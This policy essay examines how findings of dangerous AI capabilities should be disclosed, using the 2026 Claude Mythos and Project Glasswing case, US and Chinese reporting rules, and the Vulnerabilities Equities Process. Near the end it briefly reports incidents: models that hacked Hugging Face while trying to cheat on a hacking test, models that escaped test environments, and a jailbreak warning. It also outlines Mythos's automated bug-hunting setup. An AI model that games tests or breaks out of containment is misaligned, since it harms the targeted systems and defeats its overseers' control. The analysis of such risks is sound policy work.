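Reporting a dangerous capability that has no patch works out well only if adversaries don't know about the capability, or can't access it, while defenders work. Adversaries can find out through a leak, a spy or a careless post on social media. They can gain access if they steal the model, if its developer publishes the weights too early, or if another developer catches up.

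Hacking is probably the easiest case for the scheme, because the danger consists of ordinary vulnerabilities that software makers can patch. Even here, a year's lead looks optimistic, because AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only months.

A second scenario, about biology, is harder. Academic testers find that a new version of an AI design tool produces a larger share of workable designs for viruses. Companies that make DNA to order mostly screen for sequences that resemble known pathogens, but the tool can design dangerous ones that look different. A military laboratory confirms the finding, and agencies begin developing screening with DNA companies that does not rely on resemblance. The agencies might also require each design to carry a signed certificate describing its intended function, and use the tool to speed up vaccine development. O'Brien and colleagues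 assume that many more groups could build a similar tool within six to twelve months. This scenario has no epilogue, so it is unclear whether the new screening arrives in time.

Both scenarios take place inside the United States, and other countries appear mainly as adversaries. The US government could warn its Five Eyes partners, or the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. To reassure other countries about its intentions, it could file annual reports like those that members of the Biological Weapons Convention file about their laboratories. China also belongs to that convention, so the example is relevant to relations between rivals.

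O'Brien and colleagues do not pursue it, however. They name China as a priority country for capability reporting but leave a Chinese reporting system outside the scope of their work. They also leave open what the United States should share with other countries and how it should obtain findings from them.

### Telling other developers, or stopping work

Developers could also tell each other about dangerous capabilities. In 2023, Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a "responsible disclosure process" through which companies would share significant risks and ways to reduce them. It cited coordinated vulnerability disclosure as the model, and Anthropic was already piloting the idea with other AI companies. The statement does not explain what a company should do about a risk it has no remedy for.

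*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out in more detail who should receive which information. Governments would see almost everything, including plans for future training runs. Other developers and independent experts would learn about dangerous capabilities, incidents and precautions, but not about commercially sensitive information such as a model's design. To prevent free-riding, a developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own.

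Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that companies might refuse to report because a report could help a competitor, damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. They add that a duty to disclose test results might discourage thorough testing. They suggest removing the developer's name from reports to competitors, though the tests themselves may reveal who the developer is. Companies could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. If the scheme became law, it could protect companies from liability for what they disclosed.

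In their list of biological findings, Kolt and colleagues would send competitors and outside experts details of the tools and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) that testers used to bring out a model's abilities. But O'Brien and colleagues would omit fine-tuning techniques even from reports to the government, because of commercial secrecy and the risk of theft. Their caution is also wiser on safety grounds, because someone who already has a similar model may need only the method to make it dangerous.

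A more drastic response to the same finding is to pause work. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests pause some of its research and notify other developers, who pause related work too. The developers analyse the capability, put precautions in place and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions: a voluntary one that relies on public pressure, an agreement among developers, one in which a single auditor tests every developer's models, and a legal requirement.

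A pause gives defenders more time by delaying when other developers catch up. Disclosure alone cannot do this, and it may speed competitors up by alerting them. But a voluntary pause is hard to combine with secrecy, because the public cannot press a company to stop unless it knows about the failed test. Competitors who agree to pause together may also violate antitrust law, which *Coordinated Pausing* treats as a major obstacle. A pause that covered only American companies would give developers elsewhere a chance to catch up.

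### How the parts compare

AI developers have borrowed from computer security before, with mixed results. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 text generator in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how critics used the same comparison to argue for openness. Two master's students published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was futile, and one objected that embargoes on software flaws often last only about a month.

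Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing software flaws usually helps defenders because patches are quick to write, solve the problem completely and spread easily. Anyone who applies the same disclosure practices to AI has to check whether fixes for AI also have these properties.

| Part | Software vulnerability | AI flaw | Capability finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The software's maker | The developer of each affected model | Nobody; a developer controls only its own model |
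| Fix | A patch | Retraining or filters, which usually leave some attacks working | Limits on access, and stronger defences for whatever is at risk |
| Reproducibility | The bug usually appears again under the same conditions | The trick works some of the time | The score depends on the testers' skill and budget |
| Severity scale | A common score, widely used | Draft scales for jailbreaks | Thresholds that each company or government sets for itself |
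| What ends the embargo | A patch or a deadline | A fix, if the developer's rules allow publication | A leak, a theft, a release or a competitor catching up |
| What publication gives away | The bug's location, and often how to exploit it | A trick that may still work on other models | The fact that the goal is achievable, and sometimes how to reach it |

Longpre and colleagues note that software disclosure offers no precedent for many AI flaws. Capability findings differ from software vulnerabilities in every row of the table, and some of these differences are easier to manage than others.

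### Defending without a patch

The most obvious difference between dangerous AI capabilities and software vulnerabilities is the missing patch. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits ordinary habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that engineers cannot quickly change. Similarly, in 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

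Even so, many defences require little knowledge of how an attack works. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. They use this to argue against publishing nuclear research, because the blueprint would help attackers much more than defenders. The example is also encouraging, because people can build the bunker without the blueprint. They mainly need to know roughly how large the explosion would be and that fallout is dangerous.

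A report to defenders could follow the same rule by describing what an attack might do and leaving out how testers got the model to help with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several defences that suit this approach, such as screening DNA orders and checking customers' identities. A finance department can also require a call back before it transfers money, which works regardless of which program was used to imitate the boss.

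The rule has exceptions. In O'Brien and colleagues' biology scenario, a DNA company that knew only that AI could help design viruses might simply add to its list of known pathogens, which would not catch the new designs. The company needs to know that dangerous sequences may not resemble the ones on its list. That is much less than a recipe, so a coordinator could tell the company what its screening will miss without sending an example.

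Defenders can also get early access to the model. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that this can restore the head start that a software embargo used to provide. In the game they describe, an AI company first decides who gets its model and when. An attacker and a defender then race over each vulnerability. The attacker has to find the bug and write an exploit, while the defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

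Suppose that each side attempts one of these steps per round and succeeds half the time, except that shipping a finished patch always works. The attacker needs four rounds on average to produce a working exploit, while the defender needs seven to ship a patch. If only the defender receives a better model, one that succeeds at every step, it ships the patch in four rounds, matching the attacker's average. Much better tools than the attacker's can therefore make up for the defender's extra steps.

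Landolt and colleagues find that giving attackers and defenders a new model at the same time does not help defenders and can leave them worse off, whereas releasing it early to defenders alone does help. Their estimates of what each side could do came from a panel of language models, so the exact results deserve limited weight. Early release has some practical support, since Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 Firefox vulnerabilities before the model's public release.

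Early access works best where the model can do much of the defensive work itself. A model that helps design a virus may also help design a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe note that attempts to make a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV, have all failed. For such capabilities, restricting access to the model matters more and an embargo on the news achieves less. The company also has to decide who counts as a defender, which is awkward when some of the hospitals and power stations at risk are in a rival country.

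### Scores that depend on the testers

Two competent teams may test the same model for a capability and get very different results because one allowed it more time, better tools or more attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR showing that, on certain tasks, such choices affected the results much more than switching from one version of a model to the next.

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI measured the effect of one such choice, the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that testers let a model use on each task. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task that the leading models could reliably complete from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. No model completed AISI's 32-step simulated company network until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

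A low token limit can hide a dangerous capability from an honest tester. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. A developer that stopped at the lower limit could conclude it had nothing to report. Many attackers could also afford the larger test, since AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average.

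The problem is probably smaller in some fields. Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On a set of health-care questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. It is unclear which pattern work on biological weapons would follow, since some of it is done on a computer and some in a laboratory.

A report can address much of this by stating the test conditions. AISI recommends that testers try several budgets and publish the score at each one. If the score was still rising when testing stopped, readers know that the last score is a lower bound on the model's capability. A coordinator could require these scores and the number of attempts, and neither would help an attacker much.

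The prompts, tools and fine-tuning used to get a high score are more sensitive than the score itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be risky to share. Without the method, a state cannot repeat the test exactly, but it can run its own tests if it has access to the model. This is why O'Brien and colleagues want the government to employ skilled evaluators.

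Positive results are also more trustworthy than negative ones, so a disclosure system can pass on warnings much more reliably than reassurance. A model that takes over a simulated network can clearly do so under those conditions. If the model fails, a better-funded team might still get it to succeed a week later, and according to the Singapore document, current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability.

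Even when two teams agree on a score, they may disagree about how serious it is. O'Brien and colleagues point out that one official might use "high" for a capability expected to cause 10 deaths and another for one expected to cause 1,000. They recommend adapting the system CISA uses to sort software vulnerabilities by what the recipient should do, from tracking the problem to acting on it. This seems promising, because people can agree that a finding requires action without agreeing on how many deaths it might cause. It would help if developers and other countries could see the thresholds, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House has decided not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models.

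### How long the secret can last

O'Brien and colleagues' scheme has no equivalent of the finder's deadline. It would set time limits for companies to report a capability to the government but no date for telling the public, so nobody outside the scheme would know if an agency had received a warning and done nothing.

Technical progress will eventually end the secrecy anyway. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that at first only a few companies with enormous computing budgets can train a model with a new capability. Better methods then reduce the cost, so more and more groups can build one. Developers may also overlook a capability until after they release the model, in which case there may be no period of secrecy.

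A coordinator could use this to set a deadline. If it expected open-weight models to match a capability in about five months, it could give defenders four months to prepare and then publish a general warning along with a list of who had acted. Such forecasts are uncertain, and a theft could suddenly make one useless. But a rough deadline would put some pressure on slow agencies and give officials a reason to end the secrecy when it no longer protected anyone.

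### News that a capability exists

News that a model has a new capability may be much more useful to a rival than news that a product contains a bug. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) cites the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. A government that knows a goal is within reach can invest in it with more confidence and drop less promising lines of research. The paper warns that publishing test results could encourage new weapons programmes in this way, even if the results contain no instructions.

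*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) calls this an attention hazard, meaning that drawing attention to an idea makes harm more likely. Companies as well as governments can respond to the news. A developer that learns it has fallen behind may rush its own model out and spend less time on safety.

The danger of reporting a capability depends on who hears about it and what they already know. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A leading AI developer in a rival country is probably not in this group when the capability is one everybody expects, such as better hacking, because its own researchers test for it and can see their models improving. The report would matter more if the capability were a surprise, or if the news reached a smaller state that had not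 thought it worth pursuing.

Staying silent also does harm, because defenders need a reason to spend money. The 2019 paper on synthetic media acknowledges that telephone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number until the public is worried about cloned voices. Similarly, a power company's directors are unlikely to approve an expensive upgrade to counter a threat that nobody will describe to them.

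*Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests a compromise for reports between developers. A company would disclose only that a model had passed a threshold and would withhold the details until it released the model. If the threshold were high, competitors would learn little about exactly how far ahead the company was. They would still learn that someone had reached the threshold, so the compromise works better for capabilities that people already expect than for surprising ones.

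Officials can sometimes avoid mentioning the model. They could ask DNA companies to screen for unfamiliar sequences, or tell power companies to replace old equipment, without explaining why. A rival might guess the reason if such requests came suddenly. It would be harder to guess if the government already raised its security standards every few months and included the new requirement in the next scheduled update.

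## What happened to capability findings in 2026

By spring 2026 Anthropic's researchers had learned that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Nobody could patch this capability. O'Brien and colleagues' scheme can rely on secrecy or restricted access, and Anthropic gave up secrecy and relied on restricted access. On 7 April it told the public what the model could do, but gave only selected organisations access to it.

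### What Anthropic published

Carlini and colleagues explained that they searched for bugs by putting a copy of the model in a sealed container with a program's source code and asking it to find a security vulnerability. Each copy got a different file, so that hundreds of copies would not find the same bug, and the researchers started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain one. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important. A thousand of these runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to produce a working attack overnight, and had one by morning.

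Anthropic also published a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first model card for a model it was not selling.

More than 99% of the bugs had no patch yet, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. For some, it published hashes instead. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the document, and even a small change to the document produces a different string. Once the disclosure process for a bug is over, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company already had the document in April, though this does not prove that the bug matters.

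Outsiders could not verify much of the rest. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called this a big problem and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that Mythos was a major advance in developing exploits. Both could be right, because finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits are separate skills.

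The announcement also seems to have spurred a rival, the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek had always relied on its chief executive's personal wealth, but within months it raised $7.4 billion from investors. Three people familiar with the chief executive's thinking told Yang, Liu and Osawa that the Mythos announcement had prompted the change. DeepSeek might have needed the money anyway, since training models was becoming more expensive, but critics of publishing capability results had predicted this kind of effect.

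### Who got the model first

| When | Who | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Launch partners and US officials | Use of the model for partners, discussions for officials |
| 7 April | The public | Test results, patched bugs and hashes |
| April | AISI | Access for testing, followed by a public report |
| May | British banks | A briefing |
| June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Use of the model, once they met security requirements |
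| About September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Use of a later version, for defence only |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of it and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

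Anthropic chose its partners much as Intel had chosen companies for the Meltdown embargo, by their ability to repair widely used products. This left a similar gap, with power, water and health-care organisations poorly represented until June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced additional members. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people affected is a reasonable test, but it favours large suppliers over the hospitals and small utilities that depend on them.

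At first, confidentiality agreements kept partners from freely telling outsiders what they had found. Tech Brew reported that the partners themselves had asked for the agreements. A company has good reason to keep bugs in its own product secret, but if a bug is in a shared component, the agreement could keep other users of that component from preparing. In May, Anthropic relaxed the rules to let partners tell security teams at other firms, government agencies, open-source maintainers and journalists, among others, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had been pressing the company over the restrictions.

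The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners still had to follow standard disclosure practice. At the request of the Bank of England's governor, Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The Next Web notes that the change did not give outsiders access to the model. A company outside the programme would hear about bugs that a partner happened to find, but could not use the model to search its own code.

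### More bugs than people could fix

Anthropic itself reported bugs in open-source software. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures Openwall (2026) circulated. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 reports to 680 projects and 629 patches. The patched share had doubled from about 6% to 12%, but most reports still had no known fix.

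Checking the bugs took longer than finding them. Anthropic hired six security firms to reproduce each bug, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate bugs and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), other maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

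By these figures, Anthropic had nearly 33,000 candidate vulnerabilities that it had not reported to anyone who could fix them. Some will be false alarms or duplicates. Anthropic wants the bugs fixed, so it is not hoarding them, but a thief would find the list just as useful as an intelligence agency's secret collection of vulnerabilities. Early access to a model therefore creates a new secret to protect whenever the model finds bugs faster than people can check them.

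*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the public records after nearly five months. Of the bugs that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that only one of five reported vulnerabilities was genuine. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help with ranking vulnerabilities, but his comparison uses Anthropic's own records. A developer that warns others about its model's findings may overstate the danger without meaning to.

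Garrity also found 18 bugs that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This shows that other people were finding some of the same bugs while Anthropic's reports waited in a queue, although it does not give a rate of rediscovery.

### The jump in published vulnerabilities

Epoch AI (2026) counted high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 major software organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. The organisations published about 1,550 in June, more than three times the monthly record from before the Mythos announcement, and about 2,500 in July, five times that record. Epoch AI's earlier *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) had reported about 1,500 for June, more than 3.5 times the old record. Later corrections to the 2025 data raised that record from roughly 440 to 490.

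The increase continued into autumn. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) covers every organisation that issues CVE identifiers. Its total for serious vulnerabilities rose from 2,926 in March to 8,492 in October, then fell to 7,995 in November.

Mythos accounts for only part of this rise. The total had already more than doubled between November 2025 and March 2026, although Anthropic and some partners were using the model before its announcement. OpenAI started a similar programme in May, and the publicity probably encouraged more people to look for bugs. Organisations published more than 74,000 CVEs between April and October. Anthropic's dashboard listed only 230 CVE identifiers for bugs it had reported itself, a figure that excludes bugs partners found in their own products. But a GitHub official quoted by *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research policy, said that no single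 reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume.

The count therefore suggests that many people can now find serious bugs quickly, whether or not they have access to Mythos. Part of the increase is good news, since organisations often publish a vulnerability when they release its patch. But users have many more updates to install.

### A finding with an owner

In July Anthropic published a finding that someone could fully address. It concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a mathematical method for proving who sent a message) that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved its key strength, after 60 hours of model work and about $100,000 in usage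 costs.

Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker must do, so halving a strength of 128 bits would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Anthropic published the research on 28 July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported.

The withdrawal worked because HAWK had identifiable designers, other candidates could take its place, and nobody had yet deployed it. A similar attack on a signature scheme already in use would have been much harder to handle, because banks, browser makers and governments would have had to replace it. The result was also evidence that a model could do original cryptographic research cheaply, and the designers could do nothing about that capability.

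### What allies and China were offered

AISI tested Mythos Preview within days of the announcement and published its results, so Britain had an early independent assessment. The European Union waited longer for access. Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days, Anthropic offered ENISA access.

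The two sides then had to agree on terms. One question was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems when European bodies used its model, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. In June the US government barred foreigners from using the latest version. On 1 July the Commission said the offer had still not led to access, MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported.

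Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA could test Mythos 5 for defensive purposes but did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider said that AISI had not received 5.1 either. If AISI is right about how quickly open-weight models catch up, the three months of negotiation used up much of the lead that early access was supposed to give European defenders.

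Anthropic refused a Chinese request for the model. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, citing the New York Times, reports that a representative of a Chinese think tank made the request to Anthropic officials at a closed-door meeting in Singapore. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had organised the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial discussion that can prepare the way for formal talks. US officials said that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House National Security Council reacted with alarm.

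The refusal is understandable because Anthropic could ask a Chinese institution to use Mythos only for defence, but would struggle to tell whether the institution was looking for bugs to patch or to exploit. The company could still have offered something smaller than access to the model, such as a briefing like the one for British banks or a private report of bugs in Chinese software.

Chinese defenders benefited from what Anthropic and its partners made public. Chinese companies can, like anyone else, install the patches for projects listed on Anthropic's dashboard, which include Linux, OpenSSL and the web server nginx. They also received the same public warning on 7 April. They could not use Mythos to search their own software for bugs, although companies such as 360 claim to have their own bug-finding systems.

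### How the US government became an early recipient

US officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic before the announcement, despite a serious dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the White House was considering using the model across the federal government, while other officials were trying to blacklist Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that the NSA was using the model.

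In May the Pentagon confirmed that it was using Mythos to find and patch vulnerabilities in government systems. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that testing had found weaknesses in secret systems too. The tests on secret systems are a strong argument for giving a government early access, because nobody outside it could have run them.

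The dispute shows why a developer might hesitate to share findings. A federal judge ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, but a senior official said a week later that the designation still applied. The liability protection for companies that share vulnerability information with the government is also precarious, because in September Congress extended it only until 11 December.

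Trump's order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design this voluntary framework. That month, the Commerce Department also imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either one.

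The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found may not have been the only reason for the restrictions. AInauten, an AI news site, cites unconfirmed reports that officials feared Chinese access, although the Trump adviser David Sacks emphasised a jailbreak warning. Anthropic said China had not come up in the talks. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic worked to address the department's concerns. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 initially returned only for approved American organisations.

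The episode shows that the government can respond quickly to a finding. It also makes the June order look less voluntary than its wording suggests, because a developer that declines to share a model knows that the government can restrict the model anyway. The ban kept defenders in friendly countries from using a model that the US government was using to protect its own systems.

### Senator Warner's bill

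A bill by Senator Mark Warner, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The NSA would receive the model's weights and the software needed to run it. A developer that broke the rule would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

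The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A new board of officials and outside experts would develop tests to make this definition more precise. The drafting still needs work. For example, the bill bases the daily fine on how long a model is available without security guidance, but calls that guidance voluntary.

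Warner's bill has not become law. The text he published in July leaves the bill number and the committee blank. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, he will have to introduce it again.

The questions used to judge China's reporting rule also apply to the American arrangements:

| Test | June 2026 order | Warner's bill | China's RMSV |
|---|---|---|---|
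| Trigger | A developer volunteers a model before release | A developer is about to release a frontier model | A vendor learns of a vulnerability in its product |
| Detail | Use of the model for up to 30 days | The weights and everything needed to run them | A technical description within two days |
| Recipient | Federal agencies, under a framework the White House has not published | The NSA | MIIT, then the police ministry and CNCERT/CC |
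| Limits on use | Not public | None in the clause that requires access | None on state agencies |

Warner's bill would go further than China's rule in one respect. A report to MIIT describes one vulnerability and loses much of its value once users install a patch. With the weights of a model like Mythos, the NSA, which also hacks foreign networks, could search for new vulnerabilities in any software it chose. A Chinese official could reasonably reach the same conclusion about the bill that American commentators reached about the RMSV.

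The bill has a defensive provision that the RMSV lacks. It would create a secure test site where companies that run critical infrastructure could try a model against their systems before the model is released. The NSA would share guidance on reducing the threats found in testing, although researchers could not publish classified or proprietary information. Congress could make the bill mainly protective by sending the weights to a body without a hacking mission or by barring the NSA from using them for attacks, but only the first option would do much to reassure a foreign government.

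Both American arrangements also begin quite late, because a model's release triggers them. Warner's wording would probably cover a programme like Glasswing, in which outside companies use the model, but not a model that a developer keeps for its own staff. An internal model could be just as dangerous if stolen. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical company reported its finding partway through training, before either arrangement would apply.

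### Publishing the results

Government institutes and developers also published capability findings openly in 2026. AISI's report on GPT-5.5 came out on 30 April, about two weeks after its report on Mythos Preview. An issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) from that week argues that the GPT-5.5 report mattered more than its scores suggested, because it showed that Mythos was not a special case. AISI suggested that if hacking skill came from general improvements in reasoning and coding, further advances might follow quickly. Because the report was public, power companies in any country could use that warning.

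The American institute, CAISI, published a test of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about the same time. It used 285 hacking challenges and found that the model was the most capable from China so far but about eight months behind the leading closed models. The Chinese government could read the assessment as soon as American companies could. Neither state gave the other privileged information, and no official had to negotiate an exchange.

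In early September OpenAI rated its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first model to reach that level on the company's scale. It reported that Astra had found two zero-days unaided during testing, broken out of a browser's protections and taken full control of a hardened operating system. As Anthropic had in April, OpenAI combined a public warning with restricted access, limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to vetted users.

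Some findings also came from accidents. In late July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. According to Epoch AI, the models combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems. The incident was more convincing evidence of what the models could do on real networks than a score on a simulated one, but it came from a containment failure.

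Publication treats countries more equally than the other arrangements, and recipients don't have to promise anything about how they will use the information. Its main weakness is that it depends on developers being willing to have their models tested and to report what happens. Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers for several weeks after its models escaped from test environments in July. The pause was sensible, but it cut off a source of public findings just as models were becoming more capable. A public report also gives defenders no head start, so publication works better alongside early access than as a replacement for it.

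### Who should choose the first recipients

Four employees of the American cable company Comcast argue in a paper published by Aspen Digital that developers should not decide alone who gets early access to a model. Their alternative, which they call "Responsible Advanced Access", is a set of public rules developed through open debate, as the common standards for coordinated vulnerability disclosure were. The rules would state who is eligible, in what order recipients get access, what they must do, who coordinates the process and what happens to anyone who misuses a model.

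The paper's best argument is that an AI company may overlook an important operator, because no AI company knows all the software that telephone networks, power stations and banks depend on. The paper also warns that early access can give one company an advantage over its competitors, and that when the criteria are secret, excluded companies cannot tell why they were left out. The concern is fair, although Comcast would itself be a natural candidate for early access. *Policy Pulse* reported in September that neither OpenAI nor Google had published the criteria for their vetted programmes, and complained that such lists leave out independent researchers and volunteer maintainers.

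There is a reasonable case for letting developers choose who gets access to a dangerous capability. They learn of it first, and they can grant access within days, watch for misuse and withdraw access if necessary. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos before the public announcement, when a government committee might still have been debating who qualified. Leaving the choice to developers also keeps an intelligence agency from controlling the list. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

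The need for speed justifies letting developers choose the first recipients in an emergency, but not keeping the criteria secret for months. Developers could apply published criteria just as quickly, and publishing them would let excluded organisations point out mistakes. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. It explained its reasons for expanding Glasswing in June, and in October it let security professionals apply for three levels of access. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

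The Aspen paper presents its scheme partly as a way to help the United States stay ahead of China, and its five questions do not address what foreign defenders should receive. If access depended only on the harm an attack could cause, some of China's largest cloud and telephone companies would qualify, since a successful attack on them could affect well over 100 million people. A developer could reasonably refuse them the model and still tell them about the bugs it found in their products. The RMSV would then require each company to report those bugs to MIIT.

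## When a state keeps a finding secret

A government that learns of a vulnerability unknown to the vendor, called a zero-day, can tell the vendor or keep the flaw for its own hackers. The choice is difficult because a good zero-day can be an intelligence agency's only way into a computer. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes zero-days as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China. The United States and Britain each make the choice through an internal procedure called an equities process, and both have published an outline of theirs. China requires vendors to report flaws to the state, but that rule does not specify how agencies should choose.

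### How the United States decides

The American procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from the Obama administration. The Trump administration published the VEP's charter on 15 November 2017. By then the government had lost control of some of its secret hacking tools, and attackers had used them against victims in the United States and abroad, as The Washington Times (2017) reported.

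Under the charter, an agency that finds a vulnerability unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which Inside Privacy identifies as the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other members, and any agency with an interest in the flaw says whether it wants to disclose it or keep it secret. Disagreements go to an Equities Review Board with representatives from ten bodies: the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus, and an agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.

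The charter groups the board's criteria under four headings. The defensive criteria include how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The second heading covers how useful the flaw is for intelligence, policing or military operations, and whether another method would work as well. The last two cover damage to the government's relations with companies and with other countries. The charter doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so two boards could apply it honestly to the same flaw and reach opposite decisions.

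The NSA, which both defends secret government networks and hacks foreign ones, runs the office that handles every submission. Other agencies can outvote it, but they will often depend on its experts to explain how serious a flaw is. The Commerce Department, for example, is unlikely to win an argument about a bug that only the NSA fully understands.

Some flaws never reach the board. The charter allows agreements with foreign governments or private companies to restrict what the government may disclose, and makes an exception for certain sensitive operations. An agency that buys a hacking tool can therefore agree not to reveal how the tool works. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI said it could not submit the method it had bought for unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone because it had not bought the technical details.

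The public knows little about the results. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* covers a single year, fiscal 2023, in which the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities. Of these, 29 were new and 10 had been submitted in earlier years and reconsidered. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says that Congress's intelligence committees also receive the number submitted and the number excluded from review, but in a classified report. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether 39 was nearly all of the flaws or a small fraction. The ten reconsidered flaws show that the board sometimes changes its mind, though only after leaving users exposed for a year or more.

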